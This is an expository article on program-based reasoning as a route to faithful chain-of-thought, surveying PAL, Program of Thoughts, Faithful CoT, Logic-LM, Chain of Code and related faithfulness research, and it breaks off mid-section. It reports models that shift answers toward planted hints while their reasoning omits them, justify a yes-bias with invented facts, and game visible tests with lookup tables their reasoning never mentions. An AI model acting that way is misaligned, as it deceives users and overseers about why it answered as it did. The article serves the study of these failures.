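# Program-based reasoning as a route to faithful chain-of-thought

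## Why a model's written reasoning may not explain its answer

In program-based reasoning, a language model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the output is the answer. More commonly, the model reasons in ordinary prose and then states the answer itself. Program-based reasoning is partly a response to the concern that this prose can seem to explain the answer when it doesn't.

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a question, it writes a reply one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, predicting each token from all the text so far. A chain-of-thought is step-by-step text that the model writes before its answer. Users first obtained such chains by showing the model a few worked examples, or by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the question. Newer systems, called reasoning models, routinely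 write long chains because their developers trained them by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model writing its reasoning before its answer does not necessarily mean the reasoning caused the answer. When the model produces the answer, its input still includes the question, and nothing in the procedure forces it to use the reasoning. It may compute the answer from the question alone, perhaps because the question resembles one in its training data or because some detail of the wording favours a particular option. The paper calls reasoning post-hoc when the model writes it after the conclusion is already fixed.

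### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about explanations of NLP systems in general. It defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people.

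Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation cites earlier convictions but the prediction really rests on the defendant's neighbourhood, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. They think this may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it. An explanation can also be faithful but persuade nobody, as when a model picks the longest option in a multiple-choice test and writes that it did so.

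Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. Suppose a model is asked how many cars are in a car park after two cars join the three already there. If it multiplies, writes down that it multiplied, and answers six, the answer is wrong but the explanation is faithful and shows where the error lies. A model that has memorised a textbook problem may instead give the right answer with a derivation that played no part in producing it. Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to do without answer keys, because people need explanations of a model's mistakes at least as much as of its successes.

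They also want such tests to avoid human ratings of the explanation, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. To show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system, since highlighted words would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would not show how the model decided.

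Jacovi and Goldberg are equally wary of methods described as "inherently interpretable", a claim they say still has to be verified. They point to attention weights, numbers inside a network that many researchers had read as showing which parts of the input the model relied on. Later work called that reading into question. The warning applies to programs too. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They ask instead whether it is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or kind of input.

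### When the answer does not follow from the reasoning

A model's written reasoning sometimes visibly fails to lead to its answer. Jason Wei and colleagues, whose 2022 paper made chain-of-thought popular, described the method as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model". But in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) found a chain-of-thought response to a grade-school arithmetic problem that gave "0" as its final answer, even though the number 0 appeared nowhere in the reasoning above it. The written steps therefore did not produce the answer.

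This also happens outside arithmetic. In another of their cases, the chain correctly establishes that a hummingbird weighs much more than a pea, but the model answers "yes" although its reasoning implies "no". In a third, a household robot's plan includes picking things up and putting them down, although the reasoning mentions only visits to the table and the counter. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a user who corrects a faulty step by hand may still get a wrong answer on the next attempt, because the answer need not depend on that step.

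These failures were hand-picked, so they do not show how common the problem is. They are also easy to spot, because the chain and the answer disagree. Lyu and colleagues point out that agreement between the two does not show that the chain is faithful, since nobody knows how the model reached its answer. Testing whether the chain is faithful requires an experiment.

### Changing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

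One kind of experiment alters the chain of thought to see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues collected chains from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each chain short after every sentence and asked the model for its answer at each point. If the model already gives its final answer before the reasoning is complete, the rest of the reasoning did not produce that answer. On three sets of school science questions, the chain changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Planting a mistake in the chain gave nearly the same ranking of tasks by how much the answer depended on the chain.

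The same model can rely heavily on its chain of thought in one task and almost ignore it in another. The gain in accuracy from the chain doesn't indicate how much the model relies on it. On a set of logic questions, the chain improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the model's answers depended on the chain more than they did in any other task except algebra.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, link the difference to task difficulty. They took reasoning chains that had led Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, to a correct answer, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school arithmetic, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The type of error could have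 caused some of that spread, since only the arithmetic problems had received altered numbers, so Jia and Mu swapped the types. Verbal errors in the grade-school problems still led to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time, and altered numbers in harder multistep arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time.

When a model ignores a planted mistake and reaches the right answer, its written steps fail to account for the answer, even though the model is behaving well. What matters is how difficult the task is for the particular model, which fits an earlier finding by Lanham and colleagues that larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most tasks. If that pattern holds, the chains on any fixed task explain less as models improve. Jia and Mu worked with models of seven to nine billion parameters, so the exact rates may not carry over to the largest systems. They also note that they measure only whether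 the chain constrains the answer. A chain could do that and still misdescribe the computation inside the network.

### Hint experiments

In another kind of experiment, researchers leave the chain unedited, add a cue to the question to influence the answer, and check whether the chain mentions it. The design goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), who in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* added cues to the prompt that favoured a particular answer, such as a suggested answer or example questions whose answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the favoured ones. According to Chua and Evans's (2025) summary in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, the chains justified the new answers without mentioning the cues.

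Chua and Evans repeated the test on reasoning models. One of their questions asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly answers "Mississippian", but switches to option B, "Hohokam", when the line "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B" is added to the prompt. In one reply, the chain of thought describes Mississippian as seemingly the best fit but includes the professor's choice as something to respect. In another, it contains only the claim that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds and grew maize and squash, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that the professor's opinion influenced the answer.

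Among answers that switched in this way, the chains of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but lacks the reasoning training. But DeepSeek-R1's rate was only 25% when the cue was a black square printed beside the favoured option. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", every model's rate was close to zero.

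Later studies with similar designs reported quite different rates of acknowledgment. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six types of hint and found that the chains acknowledged an influential hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the same six types to twelve open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgment may explain the difference.

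Measured faithfulness depends heavily on the standard used to judge it. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran three automatic classifiers over the same 10,276 hint-influenced answers. Their overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points, so it would be unwise to quote any one of them as a model's faithfulness. Still, the studies consistently find a gap between the written reasoning and what influenced the answer. Even the best model in *Lie to Me* left out the hint in about one influenced answer in ten.

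A more basic objection is that omitting something is different from misrepresenting it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a network's computation is spread over many parallel operations, so any written account must omit much of it, and a missing hint may show only that the chain is incomplete. They drew up to 128 chains per question from three small models and estimated the chance that at least one chain in a batch of *k* mentions the hint. With the professor hint and batches of sixteen, that chance reached about 90% for one model and stayed below 50% for the other two. They also found that a chain can carry part of the hint's effect on the answer without ever mentioning the hint.

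The argument about incompleteness is good and should lower confidence in the more pessimistic readings of hint experiments. The batch measure is weaker support for it. If each chain mentions the hint with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* chains mentions it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which rises with *k* for any *p* between zero and one. If *p* is 13%, the chance across sixteen chains is 89%. Someone reading a model's reasoning normally sees only one chain, so the 13% is the relevant figure for them. Extra chains also made little difference with the black-square hint and with hints hidden in formatting tags. The 2026 version of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* claims only that the absence of hint words does not by itself prove unfaithfulness, and it accepts that some chains may well be unfaithful.

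The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes asking models to compare two things, then separately asking the same question with the order reversed. When the question was about the release dates of two films, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "yes" 25 times out of 25 in one order and 23 times out of 25 in the other. Both answers cannot be right, but the model's reasoning supported each by giving one of the films, *Puratchikkaaran*, different release dates. The model did not know the real date. Arcuschin and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward "yes" that the model then justifies in its reasoning. They concede that the wording of a question might instead change which facts the model recalls, in which case the reasoning would be mistaken but would still reflect how the model reached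 its answer. However, they found traces of the bias in the network's internal activity before the reasoning began, which counts against this alternative.

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026), telling eleven models to disclose what influenced their answers did not make their explanations more reliable. Without special instructions, the models mentioned an embedded hint in 20.7% of trials. This rate is not comparable with those above because it includes trials in which the hint had no effect. Instructing the models to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%. But the same instruction led them to report a hint 68.2% of the time in a control test on questions that contained none, and it cut accuracy by 15.9 percentage points in a further test.

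Lyu and colleagues proposed having the model write its reasoning as a program, without stating the answer itself. Running the program produces the answer, so the answer can be 0 only if the written steps, carried out exactly, yield 0.

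## How the methods turn a question into a program and an answer

GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school arithmetic problems, contains a question about someone called Natalia. She sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the task is to find how many she sells in the two months together. With program-based reasoning, a model might reply with three lines of Python, a general-purpose programming language:

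```python
clips_april = 48
clips_may = clips_april // 2
answer = clips_april + clips_may
```

The model writes these lines and then stops. They reflect one reading of the question, in which 48 friends means 48 clips (an unstated assumption that each friend bought exactly one), "half as many" means dividing by two, and "altogether" means adding. A Python interpreter, which contains no language model, then runs the lines in order. It stores 48 as `clips_april`, halves it to get 24 (`//` is whole-number division), adds the two numbers and returns 72. The model can write the program without working out 24 or 72, because neither number appears in it.

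Writing the program is the translation step, and running it is the execution step. A solver is any tool that executes the model's program by fixed rules, and here it is the Python interpreter. In an ordinary chain-of-thought, the model would write something like "She sold 24 clips in May, which makes 72", and would predict both numbers itself. With a program, the model doesn't need to do this arithmetic. It may still have learned the result, because the question and its worked solution are public on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face and may well have been in its training data.

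### PAL and Program of Thoughts

Two research groups published close variants of this procedure in late 2022. *PAL* (program-aided language models; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gives the model a few examples before the new question. In a chain-of-thought prompt, each example consists of a question, reasoning and an answer. *PAL* replaces the reasoning with a program and leaves out the answer. The model follows this pattern and writes a program without an answer. The interpreter then runs the whole program once.

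They point out that one could also run the program piece by piece and show the model each result before it writes the next piece. They chose a single run at the end for simplicity. This affects faithfulness because the model never sees an output and so cannot adjust or overrule one.

In one of Gao and colleagues' arithmetic examples, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores the three numbers under names such as `money_initial` and `bagel_cost`, multiplies to get the amount spent, and subtracts that from $23 to get 8. Python would return the same result with names like `a`, `b` and `c`, but Gao and colleagues chose descriptive names to keep the code tied to the things in the question. They also let the model write comments, lines beginning with `#` that Python skips, but dropped comments from the arithmetic examples because they brought no further benefit.

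PAL programs can do more than arithmetic. One question lists a row of coloured objects and asks for the colour of the object directly to the right of the stress ball. The program goes through the list until it finds the stress ball, then returns the colour of the next object.

*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that language models are unreliable at arithmetic. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, the chance that it gets fifty in a row right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A Python loop of a few lines performs all fifty without error. The program can also call SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to solve an equation, so the model only has to set it up. In one example, the program declares an unknown called `interest_rate`, defines further quantities in terms of it, such as the sum after two years, and passes the resulting equation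 to SymPy. The program builds the equation in steps and gives each quantity a meaningful name. Chen and colleagues contrast this with asking the model for one dense equation in *x*, which is difficult for models.

Chen and colleagues also tried giving the model an instruction without examples. The model then sometimes wrote its reasoning in comments instead of code. This defeats the purpose, because a comment can affect the result only by influencing the code the model writes after it. The model scores every candidate before choosing each token, so they made comments less likely by lowering the score of the `#` sign by 2.

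Some questions need a further step after the program has run. In a multiple-choice problem about two trains, the program returns 2.05, the number of hours after 11 a.m. when the trains meet, but the options are clock times. Chen and colleagues give the 2.05 back to the model, which converts it in prose to 1:03 p.m. and picks an option. Lyu and colleagues use a similar step on the same set of algebra problems. In one, the program computes that a flight lasts 1.0 hour, and a second prompt asks the model for the closest option. In both cases the model writes the final answer itself, and the procedure does not force that answer to agree with the program's output.

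### Subquestions, dependencies and support

Chen and colleagues and Gao and colleagues mainly wanted more accurate answers. Lyu and colleagues wanted explanations that people could rely on, and called their version Faithful CoT (CoT stands for chain-of-thought). Their prompts ask for a structured comment before each piece of code. The comment gives a subquestion, lists the earlier subquestions on which it depends, and cites support for it. In this format, the clips program would look like this:

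```python
# 1. How many clips did Natalia sell in April?
#    (independent, support: "to 48 of her friends in April")
clips_april = 48
# 2. How many clips did she sell in May?
#    (depends on 1, support: "half as many clips in May")
clips_may = clips_april // 2
# 3. How many clips did she sell in both months?
#    (depends on 1 and 2)
answer = clips_april + clips_may
```

The support can be a phrase from the question, as here, or outside knowledge, such as the fact that a week has seven days. Lyu and colleagues hope that people who cannot program will be able to follow the subquestions and fix a faulty program by editing, adding or deleting a subquestion.

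The interpreter skips these comments, so only the code determines the answer. The program would still return 72 if the comments were removed, or if comment 2 described a different calculation from the line below it. Lyu and colleagues did not require the comments and the code to agree in their main experiments. Like an ordinary chain-of-thought, the comments may therefore make the program more plausible to a reader without accurately describing how the answer was computed.

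### What the model asserts and what the solver works out

In the clips problem, the question supplies the numbers and the interpreter does the arithmetic. Other tasks leave much less for the solver to do. Lyu and colleagues include one such case among the examples they wrote for their prompts: "Would a pear sink in water?" The example first states in plain English that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre and that water has a density of 1. It then restates both facts in Datalog, a language for storing facts and drawing conclusions from them by rules, and adds a rule that the answer is yes only if the pear is denser. The equivalent in Python would be:

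```python
pear_density = 0.6
water_density = 1.0
answer = pear_density > water_density
```

The solver finds that the pear's density, 0.6, is not greater than water's, 1, so the pear floats. The solver only makes this comparison. When a model answers a new question in this format, it has to supply the facts from memory as it writes the program. If it wrote 1.2 for the pear, the solver would conclude that pears sink. The program also doesn't show where the model got the number.

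The solver does even less in a sports example, where the question is whether Sam Darnold, an American football quarterback, could plausibly have passed the puck. The program assigns "football" to the player and "hockey" to the phrase, then checks whether the two words match. In a PAL example, the question lists furniture and vegetables and asks for the number of vegetables. The program contains a table with two potatoes, one cauliflower, one lettuce, one cabbage and two onions, and adds the numbers up to seven. It doesn't test whether an item is a vegetable, because whoever writes the table has to pick out the vegetables first. Gao and colleagues did this for the example, and the model does it for a new question.

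In other tasks, the solver supplies knowledge that the program leaves out. One set of puzzles asks how two people in a short story are related. In one story, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital, Dorothy's son Vincent arrives soon afterwards, and the question is how he is related to Gabrielle. The program records that Vincent is Dorothy's son and that Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter, then has the solver combine the two relations. The solver uses a table of kinship rules, one of which makes the son of a daughter a grandson. The model does not write these rules, which Lyu and colleagues took from other researchers' earlier work. Checking the whole route to "grandson" therefore requires reading the table as well as the program. Date questions work similarly, with a Python library supplying the calendar rules. Given that yesterday was 30 April, the program adds a day and then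 another, and the library handles the change of month.

For planning tasks, Lyu and colleagues use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes a situation and a goal so that a planner can search for actions that reach the goal. When a user asks a household robot for something to eat that isn't sweet, the model's program states only that the user must end up with a snack that is not sweet. The planner already has a description of the kitchen and of the actions open to the robot, such as finding, picking up and putting down. It returns the sequence of actions, none of which the model wrote. The program therefore explains the plan's purpose, but only the planner's search explains why the plan contains those particular steps.

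### Logic-LM

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) apply this approach to logic puzzles in *LOGIC-LM*. They argue that Python suits such puzzles badly because solving them involves forming hypotheses, splitting into cases and eliminating possibilities, which is hard to write as a series of commands. Their model therefore describes the problem and leaves the solver to work out how to solve it. Translating a question into formal logic in this way is called formalization.

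Pan and colleagues use four formats, each with its own solver. The table shows a sentence in each format, in slightly simplified notation. The symbol ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and ∃ means "there is".

| Type of problem | Sentence | What the model writes | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction from rules | If a circuit is complete and has a light bulb, the bulb glows | Complete(circuit) ∧ Has(circuit, bulb) → Glowing(bulb) | Pyke |
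| First-order logic | A Czech person wrote a book in 1946 | ∃x ∃y (Czech(x) ∧ Book(y) ∧ Wrote(x, y, 1946)) | Prover9 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Of five books on a shelf, the blue one is to the right of the yellow one | Each book has a position from 1 to 5; blue > yellow | python-constraint |
| Analytical reasoning | Xena and exactly three other technicians repair radios | Repairs(Xena, radios) ∧ the number of others who repair radios = 3 | Z3 |

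The Pyke solver starts from the known facts and applies the rules until it proves the target statement, or works backwards from that statement. The Prover9 solver converts the formulas into a standard form and tests whether the conclusion is true, false or impossible to settle. The constraint solver looks for positions that satisfy every condition.

Models often make mistakes in these notations, so Pan and colleagues add a repair loop. If the solver cannot run the formulas, it returns an error message. The model receives the message, the faulty formulas and some examples of common mistakes, and writes a new version. This repeats until the errors stop or the system reaches a fixed number of attempts. The loop catches formulas that the solver cannot process, such as one containing an undefined variable, but not well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning. For example, if the model wrongly put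 the blue book to the left of the yellow one, the solver would accept the condition and solve a different puzzle.

The last stage turns the solver's output into an answer. Sometimes a fixed rule is enough, such as one that maps "entailment" to "true". In other cases, the output is a list of positions, such as convertible 1, tractor 2, minivan 3, which must be turned into the statement that the convertible is the oldest. Pan and colleagues built a rule-based version of this stage and a version that uses a language model. The language model version has the same weakness as the multiple-choice step in Program of Thoughts, because the answer again depends on how a language model interprets the output.

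Pan and colleagues promise faithful reasoning provided that the model has formulated the problem correctly. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, that condition mixes two properties. If a rule produces the final answer from the solver's output, the answer follows from the formulas whether or not they capture the puzzle. A mistranslation therefore makes the answer unreliable without breaking its link to the formulas.

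### When a model does the executing

All these methods need programs that a solver can run, which rules out a good deal of ordinary reasoning, such as detecting sarcasm, which nobody knows how to write as a short Python function. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gets around this by having the language model simulate the lines that Python can't run. The model first writes a program that may call undefined functions, such as `is_sarcastic`. Python then runs the program line by line and updates the program state, which is the current value of every variable. When a line fails, the model receives the question, the earlier lines and the history of the state, and writes the next state, from which Python continues.

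Li and colleagues illustrate this with three lines of code. The first sets `answer` to 0, and Python runs it. The second adds the result of `is_sarcastic` for the phrase "you don't say". Python cannot run this line, so the model predicts that `answer` is now 1. The third adds 1, and Python returns 2.

Letting the model simulate lines of the program weakens the link between program and answer. The model has the whole question in its context when it simulates a line, and nothing restricts it to the task the line describes. It could write a value because that value leads to the answer it was already likely to give. It may also reason in prose before giving the new state, which puts ordinary chain-of-thought in the middle of the execution. If the program hits an unrecoverable error, the model states the answer directly.

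On questions of this type, a reader can find a wrong judgement more easily with Chain of Code than with PAL, although a language model makes all the judgements in both. With Chain of Code, a model asked to count the fruits among an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums writes a loop that calls `is_fruit` on each object. It then judges the objects one at a time and records each judgement, for example that the orange is a fruit and the violin is not. A PAL program would contain only the finished table of fruits.

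The survey *Code to Think, Think to Code* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups Chain of Code with methods that use code without needing to run it. This understates the role of execution in Chain of Code, where Python runs every line it can. The description fits Program Trace Prompting much better. In that method, introduced in *Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024), the model imitates the printout of a program that does not exist.

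To build a prompt, Cohen and Cohen write a small Python program by hand that works only for the few example questions. For the sports task, the program includes a function, `sport_for`, which looks up a handful of athletes and phrases in a list. They run the program on the examples, and it prints a trace, which is a log of each function call and its return value. The prompt contains these traces and the name, description and data types of each function, but none of the code. Given a new question, the model writes a trace in the same style, and a script extracts the answer from it.

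No interpreter runs at this point, so the model predicts each value in the trace just as it predicts the words in a chain-of-thought, and the final line could contradict the lines above it. The format still lets software split a trace into its steps, because more than 99% of the function calls in the generated traces were well formed. Researchers can also prompt the model for a single step in isolation, such as `sport_for('scored a touchdown')`.

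Cohen and Cohen use this to test whether a step is modular, meaning that its result depends only on its stated inputs and not on other text earlier in the trace. Most steps passed. They also found wrong answers in which every step looked correct, which they attribute to the model inferring the wrong procedure from the examples. Testing for modularity is useful because a step that draws on unstated information gives an incomplete account of how its result was produced. But passing the test shows only that the steps are self-contained, and the model could still have chosen its answer before writing them.

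Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, do without code altogether. They keep the chain-of-thought in prose and have other language models "execute" it, which they call soft execution to distinguish it from running a program. A model known as the speaker answers a question with a chain-of-thought. The researchers cut the chain off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and give each fragment, together with the question, to three other models, the listeners. Each listener continues the reasoning to an answer of its own. The speaker's reward is the number of times a listener's answer matches the speaker's:

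r = Σ_L Σ_t 1[a(L, t) = a]

Here *L* ranges over the listeners and *t* over the fragments, a(L, t) is the answer listener *L* reaches from fragment *t*, and *a* is the speaker's answer. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so three listeners and three fragments give a maximum reward of 9. The speaker's answer does not have to be correct. Training then makes high-reward chains more likely, and a separate round of training on correct answers makes up for the resulting loss of accuracy.

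The method is based on the idea that a faithful explanation should lead someone else to the same conclusion. Jacovi and Goldberg instead require an explanation to match the process that produced the answer. A clear argument could lead every listener to the speaker's answer even if the speaker had reached it some other way. The listeners also see the question, so they may agree because they all found the same answer without help from the chain. This is more likely because the two speakers, Qwen3-14B and a version of Phi-4, were also among the listeners.

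Sivakumaran and colleagues found small but consistent gains on a hint test like those of Chen and colleagues (2025). When a hint changed Qwen3-14B's answer, the trained model credited the hint more often than the original did, by 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points on four sets of problems. However, the listeners are used only in training. In use, the speaker writes both the chain and the answer, so soft execution encourages a closer link between them but cannot enforce it.

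### Programs in current agents

Much recent work on programs as reasoning concerns agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) places PAL and Program of Thoughts among the prompting methods that led to today's tool-using systems. Another survey, *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), treats both methods as early cases of "program-delegated reasoning" and follows the idea into systems that write code, run it, read the result and revise the code. Agents also use programs to act, for instance to operate a robot or change files in a software project.

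In PAL, the program's output is the answer, but in most agents it is one more piece of text for the model to consider. A typical example is programmatic tool calling, which Anthropic documents for its Claude models. Claude writes Python code that calls several tools, such as database searches, and processes what they return. The code runs in a sealed-off environment and pauses at each call until the result arrives. Claude reads only the final output, not the intermediate results, and then continues with the task, so the model writes the reply to the user, as it does with any code interpreter. Anthropic's announcement of the feature, *advanced tool use*, gives practical reasons for using code: it handles loops, conditions and data processing well, and it keeps bulky results out of the model's limited working text.

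Some agents keep the older design, in which the program itself returns the answer. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, a system that carries out tasks on websites. For security, a model writes the whole program before seeing any content from the live site, so text on a web page cannot influence the code. A separate engine then runs the program to get the answer. If the program fails, Baya can write a new one up to three times, using an error report that leaves out the site's content. The program may also call a language model to process data and return a value of a specified type. The answer depends on that model's judgement at those points, as it does when Chain of Code simulates a line, and follows from the code everywhere else, as it does in PAL.

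## What running the program guarantees and what it leaves open

In methods such as PAL, the interpreter receives only the program, without the question or any access to the model that wrote the code. The guarantee these methods offer comes from this restriction, and a little notation shows the guarantee's scope.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let Q be the question, C the program that the model writes, and A the answer. Let E be the solver. E is a fixed function, so the same program always gives the same output. Then:

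A = E(C)

Two quantities from information theory express what follows. The entropy H(A|C) measures how uncertain the answer remains to someone who knows the program. It is zero if the program settles the answer completely, and one bit if two answers remain equally likely. The conditional mutual information I(A;Q|C) measures how much the question would reduce that uncertainty for someone who already has the program. With a fixed solver, both are zero:

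H(A|C) = 0 and I(A;Q|C) = 0

Given C, the answer is E(C) with probability 1, so H(A|C) = 0. H(A|Q,C) is also zero, because entropy cannot be negative and extra knowledge never increases it on average. Therefore I(A;Q|C), which is defined as H(A|C) − H(A|Q,C), is zero. The argument still works if Q stands for something else, such as every number inside the model. For example, anyone with the clips program can work out 72 without seeing the question about Natalia or knowing anything about the model.

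Ordinary chain-of-thought has no such property. Leaving aside the instructions in the prompt, *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) writes the probability of a chain and an answer as a product:

P(A, C | Q) = P(C | Q) · P(A | C, Q)

The last factor contains Q because the question is still in the model's input when it writes the answer. In program-based reasoning, that factor is 1 if A = E(C) and 0 otherwise, so Q drops out. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) shows this difference with causal diagrams. In the diagram that generally fits language models, the prompt affects the answer both directly and through the chain. Running a program removes the direct effect, as in the paper's ideal diagram, where the prompt affects the answer only through the chain.

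Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, use the same two quantities to judge prose chains. They call a chain sufficient if H(A|C) is low and complete if I(A;Q|C) is close to zero. They also require it to be necessary, meaning that changing the chain changes the answer. Without this third condition, prose could pass too easily. A chain that ends "so Natalia sold 72 clips" leaves almost no doubt about the answer, even if the model had settled on 72 before writing a word. With a program, the causal link is part of the design: as long as the solver stays the same, only a change to the program can change the answer. (Not every change will do so, since replacing 48 with 50 − 2 still gives 72.)

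When the reasoning is in prose, researchers can only estimate these properties, and the estimates can mislead. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to a panel of AI judges, one model's chains acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and the other's 54.3%. One measure of necessity ranked the two models in the wrong order. Programs avoid this problem because the guarantee follows from how the system works and doesn't have to be measured.

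### Where the system selects the answer

The guarantee takes the finished program as given. It does not explain why the model wrote that program and not another. To find the probability of a particular answer *a*, one has to add up over all the programs the model might have written:

P(A = a | Q) = Σ_C P(C | Q) · P(A = a | C, Q) = Σ_{C : E(C) = a} P(C | Q)

The second step works because P(A = a | C, Q) is 1 for programs that output *a* and 0 for all others. The probability of an answer is therefore the total probability of the programs that produce it.

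Suppose 90% of the programs a model writes for the clips question output 72, and the other 10% omit the halving and output 96. The solver applies the same rules to every program, so the system is more likely to answer 72 than 96 only because of the translation step, which P(C|Q) describes.

Outside influences can also affect how the model writes the program. If the question mentions that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is 96, the model might write `clips_may = clips_april`, and the program would output 96. Both H(A|C) and I(A;Q|C) would still be zero, even though the professor's remark changed the answer and appears nowhere in the program. Jia and colleagues treat an unmentioned hint as the standard example of an incomplete chain. But a program meets their completeness condition automatically, so checking it cannot reveal the hint. Meeting the condition is therefore weaker evidence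 of faithfulness for a program than for prose.

### Four programs that print 72

The guarantee also holds for programs that explain very little. Each program below answers the clips question correctly. The last column gives its output after someone changes April's sales from 48 to 60 in the code.

| Name | Code | Output | Output with April at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving program | `april = 48; may = april // 2; answer = april + may` | 72 | 90 |
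| Constant program | `answer = 72` | 72 | 72 |
| Fixed-May program | `april = 48; may = 24; answer = april + may` | 72 | 84 |
| 1.5 program | `april = 48; answer = int(april * 1.5)` | 72 | 90 |

All four satisfy A = E(C), so H(A|C) and I(A;Q|C) are zero for each. The constant program is a trivial program, meaning one with the answer written in as a constant. It contains no figure for April to change, so it still prints 72. Its output follows from its code, but the code contains no reasoning.

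The fixed-May program shows the addition but not where the 24 came from. The model must have halved 48 itself or recalled the figure. When April changes to 60, May stays at 24, and the program returns the wrong total, 84.

The 1.5 program gives the same output as the halving program for any realistic whole number of clips, because adding half of a number to itself is the same as multiplying it by 1.5. A reader cannot tell the two apart by comparing outputs, but they differ as explanations. The 1.5 program has no separate figure for May, so a reader has to work out that 1.5 stands for April plus half of April.

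Changing a number in the code shows what the output depends on inside that program, but not what the model would do with a different question. A model that tends to write constants might write `answer = 90` if asked about 60 clips. A model that remembered 72 from its training data might still write the halving program, so even the most informative of the four programs doesn't establish that the model solved the problem by halving.

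The constant program `answer = 72` only states the result, even though influence runs from the prompt through the chain to the answer. It is therefore also a counterexample to the criterion in *Correlation or Causation* (2025), which applies causal diagrams to GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 and holds that a model does "real reasoning" when influence follows that path.

Training can encourage such programs. In one experiment by Jia and colleagues, a small model was given faulty code and some tests, and was rewarded if its repaired version passed them. It soon passed nearly all the tests it could see, but its success on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. Many of its programs were lookup tables, which list the expected output for each visible test. Every output still followed from the code, but after standard training the model's chain-of-thought almost never mentioned that the code was a lookup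 table.

One possible remedy is the rule in *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) that an explanation must list the operations without giving any intermediate value or the final answer. A separate executor that has not seen the question must then recover the correct answer from those steps. The rule would exclude the constant program and the fixed-May program, but probably not the 1.5 program, since 1.5 is neither an intermediate value nor the answer.

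With GPT-4o-mini, the executor recovered 98.1% of the originally correct answers on GSM8K, but only 38.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts from outside the question. Yang says the HotpotQA figure is low because reasoning steps alone cannot supply those facts. The executor relies partly on a language model to interpret the steps, so it follows the written explanation less strictly than a program interpreter does. The test also requires a correct answer, so it would reject an explanation that accurately describes how the model reached a wrong one. A model could also work out the answer first, then write a list of operations that obeys the rule.

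### The selector objection

Before PAL was proposed, researchers in text classification already knew that a model might determine the answer first. They had split a classifier into two networks to make its labels explainable. A selector picks a few words from the text, called the rationale, and a second network labels the text from those words alone, so the rationale appears to explain the label.

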